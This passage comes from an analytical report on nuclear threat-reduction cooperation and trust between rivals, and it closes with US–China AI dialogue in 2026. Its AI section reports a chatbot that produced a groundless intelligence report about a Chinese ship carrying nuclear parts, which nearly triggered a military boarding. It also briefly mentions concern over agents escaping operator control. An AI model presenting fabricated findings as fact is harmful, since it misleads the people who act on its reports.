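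Qian's demand was partly personal. Hu explained that many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report and concluded that their country's celebrated bomb designers had copied American work. Some designers felt that even their friends and relatives doubted them. Hu and Hecker kept meeting for years, so participant trust survived between some individuals, but neither could give the other's government the statement it wanted.

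### What the two sides learned

The exchange and earlier visits gave Americans unusual access to China's weapons programme, including its leaders and some of its remote laboratories. The Americans concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe, because it apparently had not designed them to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive went off by accident. After 1999 the American laboratories lost most of this access, just as China began to modernise its weapons complex.

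Chinese specialists learned modern methods of guarding, measuring and accounting for nuclear material, but it is less clear where they applied them. Hecker says in one passage that he doesn't know how much China's military sites adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with them. In another, he says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The more cautious statement fits his evidence better.

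The two sides also wanted different things from the exchange. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. CAEP mainly wanted to collaborate in basic physics, while Washington was offering help with protecting nuclear material, which was its own concern. CAEP also had Russia as a partner for physics. Hecker found Russian sources describing cooperation between Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories from the early 1990s until at least 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons and hardly ever on security.

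### A training centre outside Beijing

Civilian cooperation recovered. American laboratories and the China Institute of Atomic Energy held a second demonstration of security technology in 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources and moved or removed thousands of other sources. Chinese experts had at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was mainly a foreign problem. He says it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to do more about it.

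The largest result was a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security. Presidents Hu and Obama announced it in 2010, and their governments signed a memorandum the following January. Physics Today's *US—China nuclear cooperation* (2011) reported that the United States would supply security equipment and expertise. The centre opened on the outskirts of Beijing in March 2016 to train people from China and other Asian countries.

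The centre opened during a bitter dispute over Chinese bases in the South China Sea, so the project had survived a serious decline in relations. It was also easier to protect than the laboratory exchange because it belonged to the civilian nuclear authorities, required no visits to weapons sites, and had been endorsed by two presidents. China owns and runs the centre, so it could continue after American officials stopped coming. Russia's security equipment had often lacked that kind of local support.

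Stanford University gave Americans a way to resume contact with Chinese weapons scientists. Between 2014 and 2020 its researchers held six workshops in Beijing, working mainly with CAEP's Center for Strategic Studies. Participants compared threats and possible responses. Brandt and Hecker (2023) explain in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that they avoided the design of security equipment, partly because American officials worried about technology leaking to China. In one exercise, young specialists from both countries imagined how terrorists might steal radioactive material and scatter it in a fictional city. At the next workshop they tried to stop some of the same plots with different sets of radiation detectors.

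From 2018 the group discussed North Korea. Hecker had visited its nuclear sites, which his Chinese colleagues said they could not do. They could compare what he had seen with the early years of China's own programme. The conversations were valuable but had little visible effect on policy. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush to Joe Biden on North Korea and says his assessments made little difference.

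Brandt and Hecker admit that the programme's success is difficult to measure. Their best evidence is that Chinese colleagues found new bureaucratic ways to continue the meetings when official policy seemed to block them. This suggests commitment, since friendly contact with Americans was becoming less useful to their careers. The pandemic stopped the workshops in early 2020.

On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from the two countries held a Track 2 (unofficial) dialogue at the Center of Excellence, which their governments had opened together ten years earlier. They discussed new reactor designs, attacks on civilian nuclear facilities, and the use of AI to detect intruders and manage data. NTI (2026), one of the hosts, said that strategic competition had "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". The participants could identify work for the two governments to do but could not commit them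 to it.

### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

From 2004 to 2019, Americans and Chinese also met 22 times to discuss nuclear strategy, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. Government officials and military officers attended these Track 1.5 meetings in a private capacity. DTRA, the Pentagon agency behind much of the work in Russia, spent about $5 million on them. The talks involved no joint technical project, so they are a test of whether sustained discussion alone can build trust.

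In *Taking Stock*, Roberts, Yao and colleagues (2020) assessed the series from the American and Chinese sides. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, had attended most of the meetings and briefly helped organise them. He and Yao thought they had learned a great deal. Regular participants might be expected to say so, but their examples are specific.

China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Americans had often dismissed this as propaganda. In 2008 they heard Chinese experts argue about whether to keep the policy, and learned that Party leaders had reviewed it and decided to keep it. According to Yao, the Americans eventually stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in an extreme crisis. The Chinese participants learned why American officials would not say openly that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.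 Some of these officials feared that Party leaders would see such a statement as weakness and act more aggressively in a crisis.

The groups also made less comforting discoveries. When they discussed a war over Taiwan, each thought the other side would have to decide to escalate. Each also believed that its own country cared more about the outcome and so could make the more credible threat. At a later meeting, the Americans warned that keeping nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites was dangerous, because an attack on one kind might look like an attack on the other. The Chinese understood the warning but saw the danger as a useful deterrent, and replied that American concern made them more confident in the practice.

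What the experts learned could also go out of date quickly. In 2008 Chinese experts told the Americans that China would improve the quality of its nuclear forces but avoid a large increase in numbers, because such an increase would contradict its "peaceful rise". They may have described their government's policy honestly, but they did not control it. By 2020 Roberts doubted that their reasoning still guided Chinese planning. Hecker puts the Chinese arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads in 2026, and the US government expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

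### Why official talks did not follow

American sponsors hoped that Track 1.5 would lead to regular talks between the governments. Presidents Bush and Hu agreed on a nuclear dialogue in 2006, and defence officials held one session at the Pentagon in April 2008. Later that year, China responded to an American arms sale to Taiwan by postponing the next session, which never took place.

The Obama administration then invited China to hold sustained talks on strategic stability. Roberts reports that Chinese experts seemed unanimous in advising their leaders to accept, but that the Party rejected their advice. These experts had worked on the subject for years and could reach the government, so the refusal is a serious problem for the view that expert agreement changes policy.

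Some Chinese participants said that Washington had never defined strategic stability precisely. They also wanted the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, and suspected that it was trying to draw China into arms reductions with Russia. By 2009 the Americans had come to think that China's leaders preferred criticising US nuclear policy to solving the problems it caused. Chinese participants were disappointed that years of explaining their concerns had not changed that policy.

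DTRA ended its support for the meetings in 2019. Roberts says they were producing fewer insights and senior Chinese officers were attending less often. American officials had also threatened to stop the series if China would not begin official talks, and they felt they had to carry out the threat. Yao adds that China had postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting after the United States imposed sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head. Chinese participants were having trouble getting visas, and several complained of harassment at American airports.

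The threat did not work, and by ending the Track 1.5 series Washington lost a source of information. The two governments held no formal arms control talks until November 2023. They held only one round before China suspended the talks in July 2024 over further arms sales to Taiwan.

### Should trust or transparency come first?

During the early Track 1.5 meetings, the Americans argued that practical measures between lower-level officials create confidence that gradually spreads up to political leaders. The Chinese argued that confidence has to start with the leaders. Without it, they said, working-level cooperation can make relations worse, and they cited the laboratory exchange and the Cox Report as proof. This is a strong example because the two groups of scientists had cooperated in the way the Americans recommended, and politicians had turned their contact into a scandal.

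China's position also follows from its smaller arsenal. A state with 100 long-range missiles might face a rival that could find and destroy 70 of them in a surprise attack and shoot down 20 of the remaining 30, so 10 would get through. If the weaker state revealed the locations of 10 more missiles, the rival could destroy those too and might shoot down all of the other 20. A state with 1,000 missiles could reveal 10 locations with little effect. When deciding whether to open a sensitive site, the weaker state therefore has a larger possible loss, *l*, and needs to be more certain of its rival's good faith before it agrees.

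Chinese experts told Roberts that the stronger power should be more open because the weaker one is more vulnerable to hidden plans and weapons. They worried less about the number of American warheads than about missile defences and accurate conventional missiles, which together might prevent China from retaliating. China still used a similar argument in 2026 to reject nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow, saying that nobody should ask "the restrained to do more".

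An American could reply that a government can disclose how many warheads it has, or explain its doctrine, without revealing where its missiles are. The argument from weakness should also become less convincing as China's arsenal grows and more of it could survive an attack. So far, this growth has not made China noticeably more open. Its leaders may be waiting until their forces are secure, or secrecy may serve other purposes, such as hiding how large an arsenal they intend to build.

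Neither government has followed its stated principle consistently. China let American intelligence analysts visit Lop Nur in 1990, when political trust was very low, because its scientists wanted to learn from the United States. American officials would not let the Chinese visit the Nevada test site in return, and later ended a working-level dialogue because they could not get a political one. Both countries have tended to favour openness when they expected to gain more from it than they revealed. The argument about sequence is partly a real disagreement about how trust develops and partly a bargaining position.

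### Cooperation as leverage after August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regards the island as its territory and had warned her not to go. On 5 August its Foreign Ministry announced eight measures in response. It cancelled talks between senior commanders, talks between defence officials and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal drugs, cross-border crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants.

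Few of these subjects had anything to do with Taiwan. China seems to have cut work because the United States valued it, much as Russia cut nuclear security cooperation in 2014. Cooperation on drugs is the clearest example, because Chinese companies were supplying many of the chemicals used to make the fentanyl that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

The military meetings served both countries, since neither wanted an accidental collision to start a war. But Chinese officers had a reason to value them less, because American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese forces operate near America's, and rules that make encounters safer also make American surveillance easier. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said at a conference in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign forces to stay away. He refused to hold a formal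 meeting there with his American counterpart while he remained under US sanctions, which Washington had imposed in 2018 when he headed the PLA's equipment department.

The channels reopened after meetings between the two presidents. Xi and Biden agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022. A year later, in California, they agreed to restore military contacts and cooperation on drugs, and the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensics institute. Defence officials met in January 2024, the maritime safety talks resumed that April, and senior commanders spoke by video in September, more than two years after China cancelled their talks.

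This order of events supports the Chinese claim that working-level contact depends on leaders. It also shows that China could obtain a modest concession for resuming cooperation on a danger it had not created alone. China gained little on Taiwan itself. American arms sales continued, and although the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei, Taiwanese officials had reportedly also preferred to meet there.

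## Has technical cooperation ever come before a lasting reconciliation?

Argentina and Brazil come closest to the order of events that functionalists expect. In the late 1970s both had military governments with plans for war against each other, and both were secretly learning to enrich uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. By 1991 they had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. They also rewrote their defence doctrines and held joint military exercises.

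The most detailed account is Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler's oral history, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). In March 2012 they brought former Argentine and Brazilian officials together in Rio de Janeiro and questioned them about some 200 pages of documents from the time, many newly declassified.

### The dam came first

Argentina and Brazil's main quarrel in the 1970s was over Itaipu, a hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream from Argentina. While the dispute lasted, the two sides tried four times to draft a nuclear agreement, following proposals from Brazil in 1967, 1972 and 1979 and from Argentina's nuclear commission in 1974. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, said in 1974 that nuclear talks could move forward only after the dam dispute was resolved. Argentina gave Brazil the same answer in August 1979.

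| Date | Nuclear contacts | Political relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–79 | Four attempts at an agreement fail | The two governments dispute the use of the Paraná |
| October 1979 | | They settle the dispute with Paraguay |
| May 1980 | First nuclear cooperation agreement | First visit by a Brazilian president since 1935 |
| 1983–85 | Argentina proposes mutual inspections | Civilians replace the generals in both countries |
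| 1987–88 | Presidents visit each other's secret plants | They sign a treaty on economic integration |
| 1991 | Joint inspection agency | Common market with Paraguay and Uruguay |

Limited nuclear cooperation grew in the mid and late 1970s, even while the dam dispute seemed intractable, according to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (2021). The two nuclear commissions began technical exchanges in January 1977, and their heads knew each other from the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These contacts probably explain why the governments could sign an agreement only seven months after settling the dispute. But Mallea and colleagues credit the settlement itself to diplomats and presidents, not to nuclear engineers.

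Democracy helps explain why the cooperation deepened, but not how it began, because military rulers signed the 1980 agreement. Raúl Alfonsín became president of Argentina in December 1983, after the armed forces lost the Falklands War. He wanted better relations with Brazil to restore his country's standing and strengthen his authority over a restless army. José Sarney became president of Brazil in 1985 because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died before taking office. Sarney had no electoral mandate of his own, and he used the talks with Argentina to assert himself against his generals.

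### Visits to secret plants

In November 1983, shortly before Alfonsín took office, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at a secret plant called Pilcaniyeu. It told Brazil's president first, in a private letter. Brazilian officials were surprised but not greatly alarmed. A diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that the supply could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

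Progress was slow at first. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat informally suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina was interested, but the Brazilian foreign ministry could not win support at home and dropped the idea. Argentina then proposed mutual inspections, but Brazil would agree only to a working group.

Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil first met in November 1985, near the Itaipu dam. A month earlier, Argentina had recorded a Brazilian military aircraft twice leaving its route to fly over Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín nevertheless offered to visit the dam with Sarney right away, to show that the old quarrel was over. In July 1987 he took Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu. That September Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín privately that Brazil could now enrich uranium too, and in April 1988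 Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian plant.

Ricupero later recalled that Brazil's success had made it easier to persuade reluctant Brazilian officials to cooperate. "It was as if we had tied the game", he said. Brazil no longer had to worry that openness would leave it permanently behind. Chinese experts similarly told Americans that the weaker power has more to lose from transparency.

The visits are better evidence of strategic trust than anything in the US–Russian or US–Chinese nuclear programmes. No treaty required them, neither country paid for access, and each president revealed a programme that his government had hidden. However, the risk was modest because neither plant could have produced much bomb material.

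Argentina's trust faced a harder test in August 1986, when a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled two deep shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Alfonsín's government decided not to make a public fuss, and a former Argentine official recalled that it asked for no further reassurance because relations were so good.

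The explanation was probably too generous to Brazil's armed forces. In 1990 a Brazilian minister revealed that the new president had received classified military plans for a nuclear weapons programme. But Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that the officers who favoured such a programme never dominated. The navy, which won the struggle over nuclear policy, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against weapons. Alfonsín was broadly right about Brazilian policy, although some Brazilian officers would have given him good reason to worry.

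### Did the specialists lead?

Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in July 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from the German research project VeSPoTec, credits an epistemic community of scientists with a founding influence on the agency. In this account, the scientists designed the inspections and persuaded their governments to make them policy.

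In the oral history, the specialists play a smaller part. An American congressman, Paul Findley, suggested mutual inspections in 1977, and Argentina's foreign ministry promoted them in the 1980s. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, Rex Nazareth, advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín to the Brazilian plant because he feared growing pressure for openness. Specialists made the inspections workable, and their long acquaintance probably reduced alarm on both sides. But Mallea and colleagues broadly agree with the scholar Jacques Hymans that the nuclear arrangements were "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust.

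Argentina and Brazil also had no nuclear arsenals, so neither government had to reveal where its warheads were or persuade an army to give them up. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that their rivalry was political and never became nuclear. The change was still considerable, since both had planned for war, but it was much easier than a similar change between Washington and Moscow would have been.

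Both governments also regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and resented a 1978 American law that restricted nuclear exports to countries outside it. ABACC was partly meant for outsiders, because mutual inspections let the two countries reassure Washington without immediately joining the treaty. That purpose ended once both had joined, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but ABACC still carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments.

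Joint industrial work has been disappointing by comparison, so political trust grew more than the technical cooperation that was supposed to produce it. Former officials told the Rio workshop that they regretted lost technical and commercial opportunities. The Brazilian institute CEBRI notes that contract talks on the next phase of a Brazilian research reactor, which involves an Argentine company, were still going on in late 2025.

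### American scientists and China

American scientists tried to restore contact with China well before their government did. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences and two other American bodies set up a committee for this purpose. In *An "Exceedingly Delicate Undertaking"*, Millwood argues that the committee's work helped prompt the two governments to establish diplomatic relations in 1979.

The committee's early years do not support the simple functionalist view that technical cooperation leads to political reconciliation. The committee encouraged American scientists to write to Chinese colleagues and avoid politics, but Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution had begun and the approach failed. By 1971 the committee had cut staff hours by three-quarters. China admitted the first American scientists that spring, just after it invited an American table tennis team. China initially preferred critics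 of the US government, and accepted the committee as a partner only after Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed it to in 1972.

Visits then became more frequent, but politics still limited them. American scientists wanted longer stays and the right to do fieldwork, while China mainly wanted to see advanced technology. In June 1977 a senior Chinese official told the committee that exchanges could not expand until the two countries normalised relations.

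Millwood's strongest evidence is what happened next. China's interest in American technology had become obvious in December 1975, when Deng Xiaoping asked President Gerald Ford for powerful computers, and the committee argued that this interest gave Washington leverage. The committee's former chairman, the geophysicist Frank Press, became President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, and Carter's main China specialist drew heavily on one of its papers. In July 1978 Press led a large delegation to Beijing and offered cooperation with government laboratories. Deng had Press telephone Carter, at 3 a.m. in Washington, to ask whether 5,000 Chinese students could come to American universities, and Carter answered that Deng should send 100,000.

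In December Deng agreed to normalisation even though the United States would continue to sell arms to Taiwan. Millwood thinks Deng probably would not have agreed without the scientists' efforts to show what American science could offer.

The usual explanation for the reconciliation between China and the United States is that both governments feared the Soviet Union. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Washington wanted a counterweight to Moscow. Millwood argues that this shared fear cannot explain why Carter succeeded where Nixon and Ford had failed. That is a good objection to an explanation based only on the Soviet threat, but the threat changed over time. In November 1978 Vietnam, China's southern neighbour, signed a treaty with Moscow. China attacked Vietnam the following February, soon after Deng returned from visiting the United States.

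Other things had changed as well. Mao had died, Deng was gaining control of policy, and Carter was willing to accept Chinese conditions that his predecessors had resisted. Carter broke off official relations with Taiwan, withdrew the remaining American troops and ended the defence treaty. Millwood's description of the result as an agreement on US terms fits the arms sales better than the rest of the bargain. Most plausibly, the Soviet threat gave both governments a reason to settle, while the prospect of scientific help made the terms more attractive to Deng and perhaps sped up the agreement.

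Even if Millwood is entirely right, the case provides little evidence about whether working together creates trust. Deng wanted technology, and Carter's officials used it as an inducement. The same thing could have happened even if the scientists had disliked each other.

Millwood's evidence also comes more from the American side. The article uses Chinese and American government records but relies heavily on those of the American scientific establishment. Du notes in a review that Millwood's later book, *Improbable Diplomats*, draws mainly on the archives of two American non-governmental organisations. Such archives record what scientists told officials more fully than what persuaded Deng.

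The reconciliation lasted in that the countries have kept diplomatic relations ever since. Their closer alignment did not last long after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 2012 Lieberthal and Wang described deep strategic distrust between the two countries despite decades of scientific exchange.

### India and Pakistan exchange their lists

India and Pakistan have a pact not to attack each other's nuclear sites, under which they exchange lists of those sites every year. They fought for four days in May 2025 but exchanged the lists again on 1 January 2026, at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to Husain's *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (2026), and relations were still frozen.

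The exchange is easy to continue because it requires little of either government. Diplomats hand over a list, no engineers cross the border, and nobody inspects the sites to check that the list is complete. Both governments also have a reason to continue it, since both would suffer if an attack spread radioactive material. A government that skipped a year would alarm the other and gain almost nothing.

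In April 2025, India suspended a more demanding arrangement, the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Under the treaty, Indian and Pakistani engineers had shared river data and inspected each other's projects through several wars. India lies upstream, so suspending the treaty put pressure on Pakistan, whereas withholding a list of nuclear sites would not have.

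The lists are therefore a useful safeguard but not a sign of growing trust. After 35 exchanges, neither country has given the other anything like the access Alfonsín gave Sarney on a single visit.

### Why the successes can mislead

Rivals are more likely to start joint projects when their relations are already improving, which can make the projects look effective even if they do nothing. Suppose relations are improving in 40 of 100 pairs of rivals. Thirty of those 40 start a joint project, but only 10 of the other 60 do. Suppose also that half of the improving pairs eventually reconcile, compared with a tenth of the rest, whether or not they start a project. Then 16 of the 40 pairs with projects would reconcile (40%), compared with 10 of the 60 without (about 17%).

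Of the 40 pairs with projects, 16 will reconcile (40 per cent), compared with 10 of the 60 pairs without projects (about 17 per cent). Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that joint projects more than double the chance of reconciliation, although they have no effect in this example.

Scientific ties respond to politics in practice too. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, examined papers co-written by scientists from different countries between 2016 and 2021. The number of papers with American and Chinese co-authors began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic and during a dispute over technology. Europe's joint papers with either country did not fall similarly. Wagner and Cai conclude that political tension mattered more than the pandemic. Researchers who find fewer joint papers before a crisis might therefore mistake an early sign of the crisis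 for its cause.

The historical record also overrepresents successes, because countries hold conferences about cooperation that worked while failed proposals stay in the archives. Scholars know about the four attempts at a nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil largely because researchers obtained the old cables.

Accounts of such cooperation usually come from the people who took part in it. Mallea and colleagues found that former officials tended to describe the nuclear cooperation as smoother than the documents showed. The officials had a political reason to do this as well as a personal one, because a success story helped Argentina and Brazil resist more intrusive international inspections. The editors tried to correct for this by confronting the officials with documents and with each other's memories. But Wheeler, one of the editors, had designed the project to study trust, and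 the volume's emphasis on the bond between Alfonsín and Sarney fits his wider theory. The presidential visits are firmer evidence than later accounts of how the two men felt.

### What the statistics can add

Large statistical studies avoid relying on a few famous cases, but they seldom measure joint technical work. In 1998 Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis found that pairs of states belonging to more of the same international organisations had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. In 2004 Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom found that the pacifying effect came mainly from well-developed bodies with a security mandate, a category that excludes most technical agencies.

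*Multiplex Communities and the Emergence of International Conflict* (2018) reports more discouraging results for groups of states linked by several kinds of cooperation at once. In the most favourable version of the analysis, these links had no association with the outbreak of conflict. In a less favourable version, states with such links were more likely to fight, possibly because states that deal with each other more often have more to quarrel about. The results do not support the idea that cooperative ties in general prevent wars, though they do not show that cooperation causes them either.

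The best evidence of cause and effect comes from trade. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, by Ling Feng and three colleagues, covers pairs of countries around the world from 1962 to 2014. As air transport improved relative to shipping, it helped some pairs much more than others, for reasons that had little to do with how well they got on. This made it possible to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* summarises the result: doubling trade between two countries reduces their probability of military conflict by roughly 30 per cent, for example from 1 per cent a year to about 0.7 per cent.

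That is a substantial effect, but trade creates profits, jobs and lobbies in both countries on a scale that no laboratory exchange can match. Trade can also prevent war by making it expensive, without increasing trust. A similar study of threat-reduction projects would be very difficult, because few rivals have run them and governments choose their partners for political reasons.

### Where trust did spread

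Argentina and Brazil are the only clear case in this report of nuclear cooperation and strategic trust growing together and lasting. One case cannot show which of its conditions were necessary, but some of them were also present in the partial successes.

In two cases, rival governments settled, or agreed to set aside, their most damaging dispute before they began technical cooperation. Argentina and Brazil resolved their dispute over the Itaipu dam before signing a nuclear agreement. The United States and China agreed in 1978 on how to handle Taiwan's status, although they left US arms sales to the island unresolved. India and Pakistan have never settled their dispute over Kashmir or agreed to set it aside.

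Leaders also had their own strong reasons to want a better relationship. Alfonsín and Sarney needed to control their armed forces and rescue weak economies, and Deng wanted to modernise China. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race when he took up his scientists' ideas. Specialists were most useful in these cases because they could reach a leader who was already looking for a way to act.

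Outside pressure also helped, but less reliably. American restrictions pushed Argentina and Brazil together, and the Soviet threat did the same for China and the United States. When the Soviet Union collapsed, China and the United States had little else to keep them cooperating. Argentina and Brazil had meanwhile built an inspection agency and a common market, which gave them reasons to continue working together.

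Even under favourable conditions, progress depended heavily on chance. Former officials told the Rio workshop that Tancredo Neves was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney and less interested in foreign policy. They doubted that nuclear cooperation would have advanced as far or as quickly if Neves had lived.

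## What have Washington and Beijing set up so far to discuss AI risks?

By December 2026 the United States and China had a government dialogue on AI and had agreed to create an incident channel for urgent warnings. Their leaders had also endorsed human control over some military decisions. The two governments had announced no joint technical work on AI, so nothing they had set up so far counted as threat-reduction cooperation.

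| Date | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials met in Geneva | Talking |
| November 2024 | Presidents affirmed human control over nuclear use | Statement of principle |
| May 2026 | Presidents agreed in Beijing to hold AI talks | Agreement to talk |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators held a first AI session | Talking |
| September 2026 | Presidents set up a dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel | Talking, and a plan for warning |
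| November 2026 | Presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to a US official | Statement of principle |

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold such talks. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and a senior diplomat led the Chinese one. In its own summary of the meeting, the American government said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government's summary said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

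Biden and Xi did agree on one principle, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of Washington, which had adopted the same policy in 2022 and had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. It is also narrow, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping it. AI could still analyse radar data or recommend targets, and a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would not have broken the promise.

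After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months later, the governments had released few details. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials in both countries had become more worried since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

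Chow also quoted Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued that Washington should talk because it would learn where China was going with AI. She said a country that stayed away would lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. American intelligence analysts visited China's nuclear test site in 1990 for similar reasons. Chu no longer speaks for the government, but Chinese officials who read her remarks would have a reason to say less in talks.

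### Trade negotiators take over

In July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in talks planned for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Quartz (2026). This was a change from Geneva, where diplomats and technology officials had held the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Bessent was chosen because the two countries' trade teams have frequent and fairly stable contact, and his role would probably tilt the talks towards trade questions, including export controls.

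The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent also wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents (AI programs that escape their operators' control), according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

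Two days before the session, CNN had reported a near-disaster from the spring. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026), a Chinese commentary, retells the story. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board it. A senior analyst then reread the report and found that it had no basis, and the military called off the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it did not know about the matter.

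Huxiu presents this incident as the origin of the alert channel, but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two. Reuters reported the plan for September talks two months before CNN's story appeared, so the story cannot have caused the talks, though it may have made a warning system seem more urgent.

### Two texts and two names

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list of eight points the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which differ by only a few words.

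| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

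The difference in wording may be only a matter of taste, but it could make it harder to decide what the channel covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American text would not cover the chatbot that misidentified the cargo ship, but the Chinese text would. The Trump administration seems to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably have the same scope, but neither defines its term.

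Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments counted the New York session as the first. Both also describe the channel as still to be created. The governments had therefore agreed to build a hotline, though some news reports made it sound as if one was already working.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. According to China's account, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed during the visit that they work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China had already asked in Geneva for the UN to have a central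 role, so this disagreement is at least two years old. The two countries can still warn each other about accidents, because that requires no global body.

### What Bessent wanted from the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They were also setting up a direct channel for quickly telling each other about serious incidents involving their own models.

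These were American expectations. China's public summary did not mention testing or human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Beijing may have agreed to discuss them without saying so, or Bessent may have been describing what he hoped to put on the agenda.

Exchanging testing methods is the item closest to technical cooperation, but it is still only discussion if officials just describe their procedures to each other. Bessent did not promise joint technical work, in which specialists from both countries would run the same test, compare results and fix the test's faults, as American and Russian engineers did with warhead monitoring equipment.

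### Did the November exchange take place?

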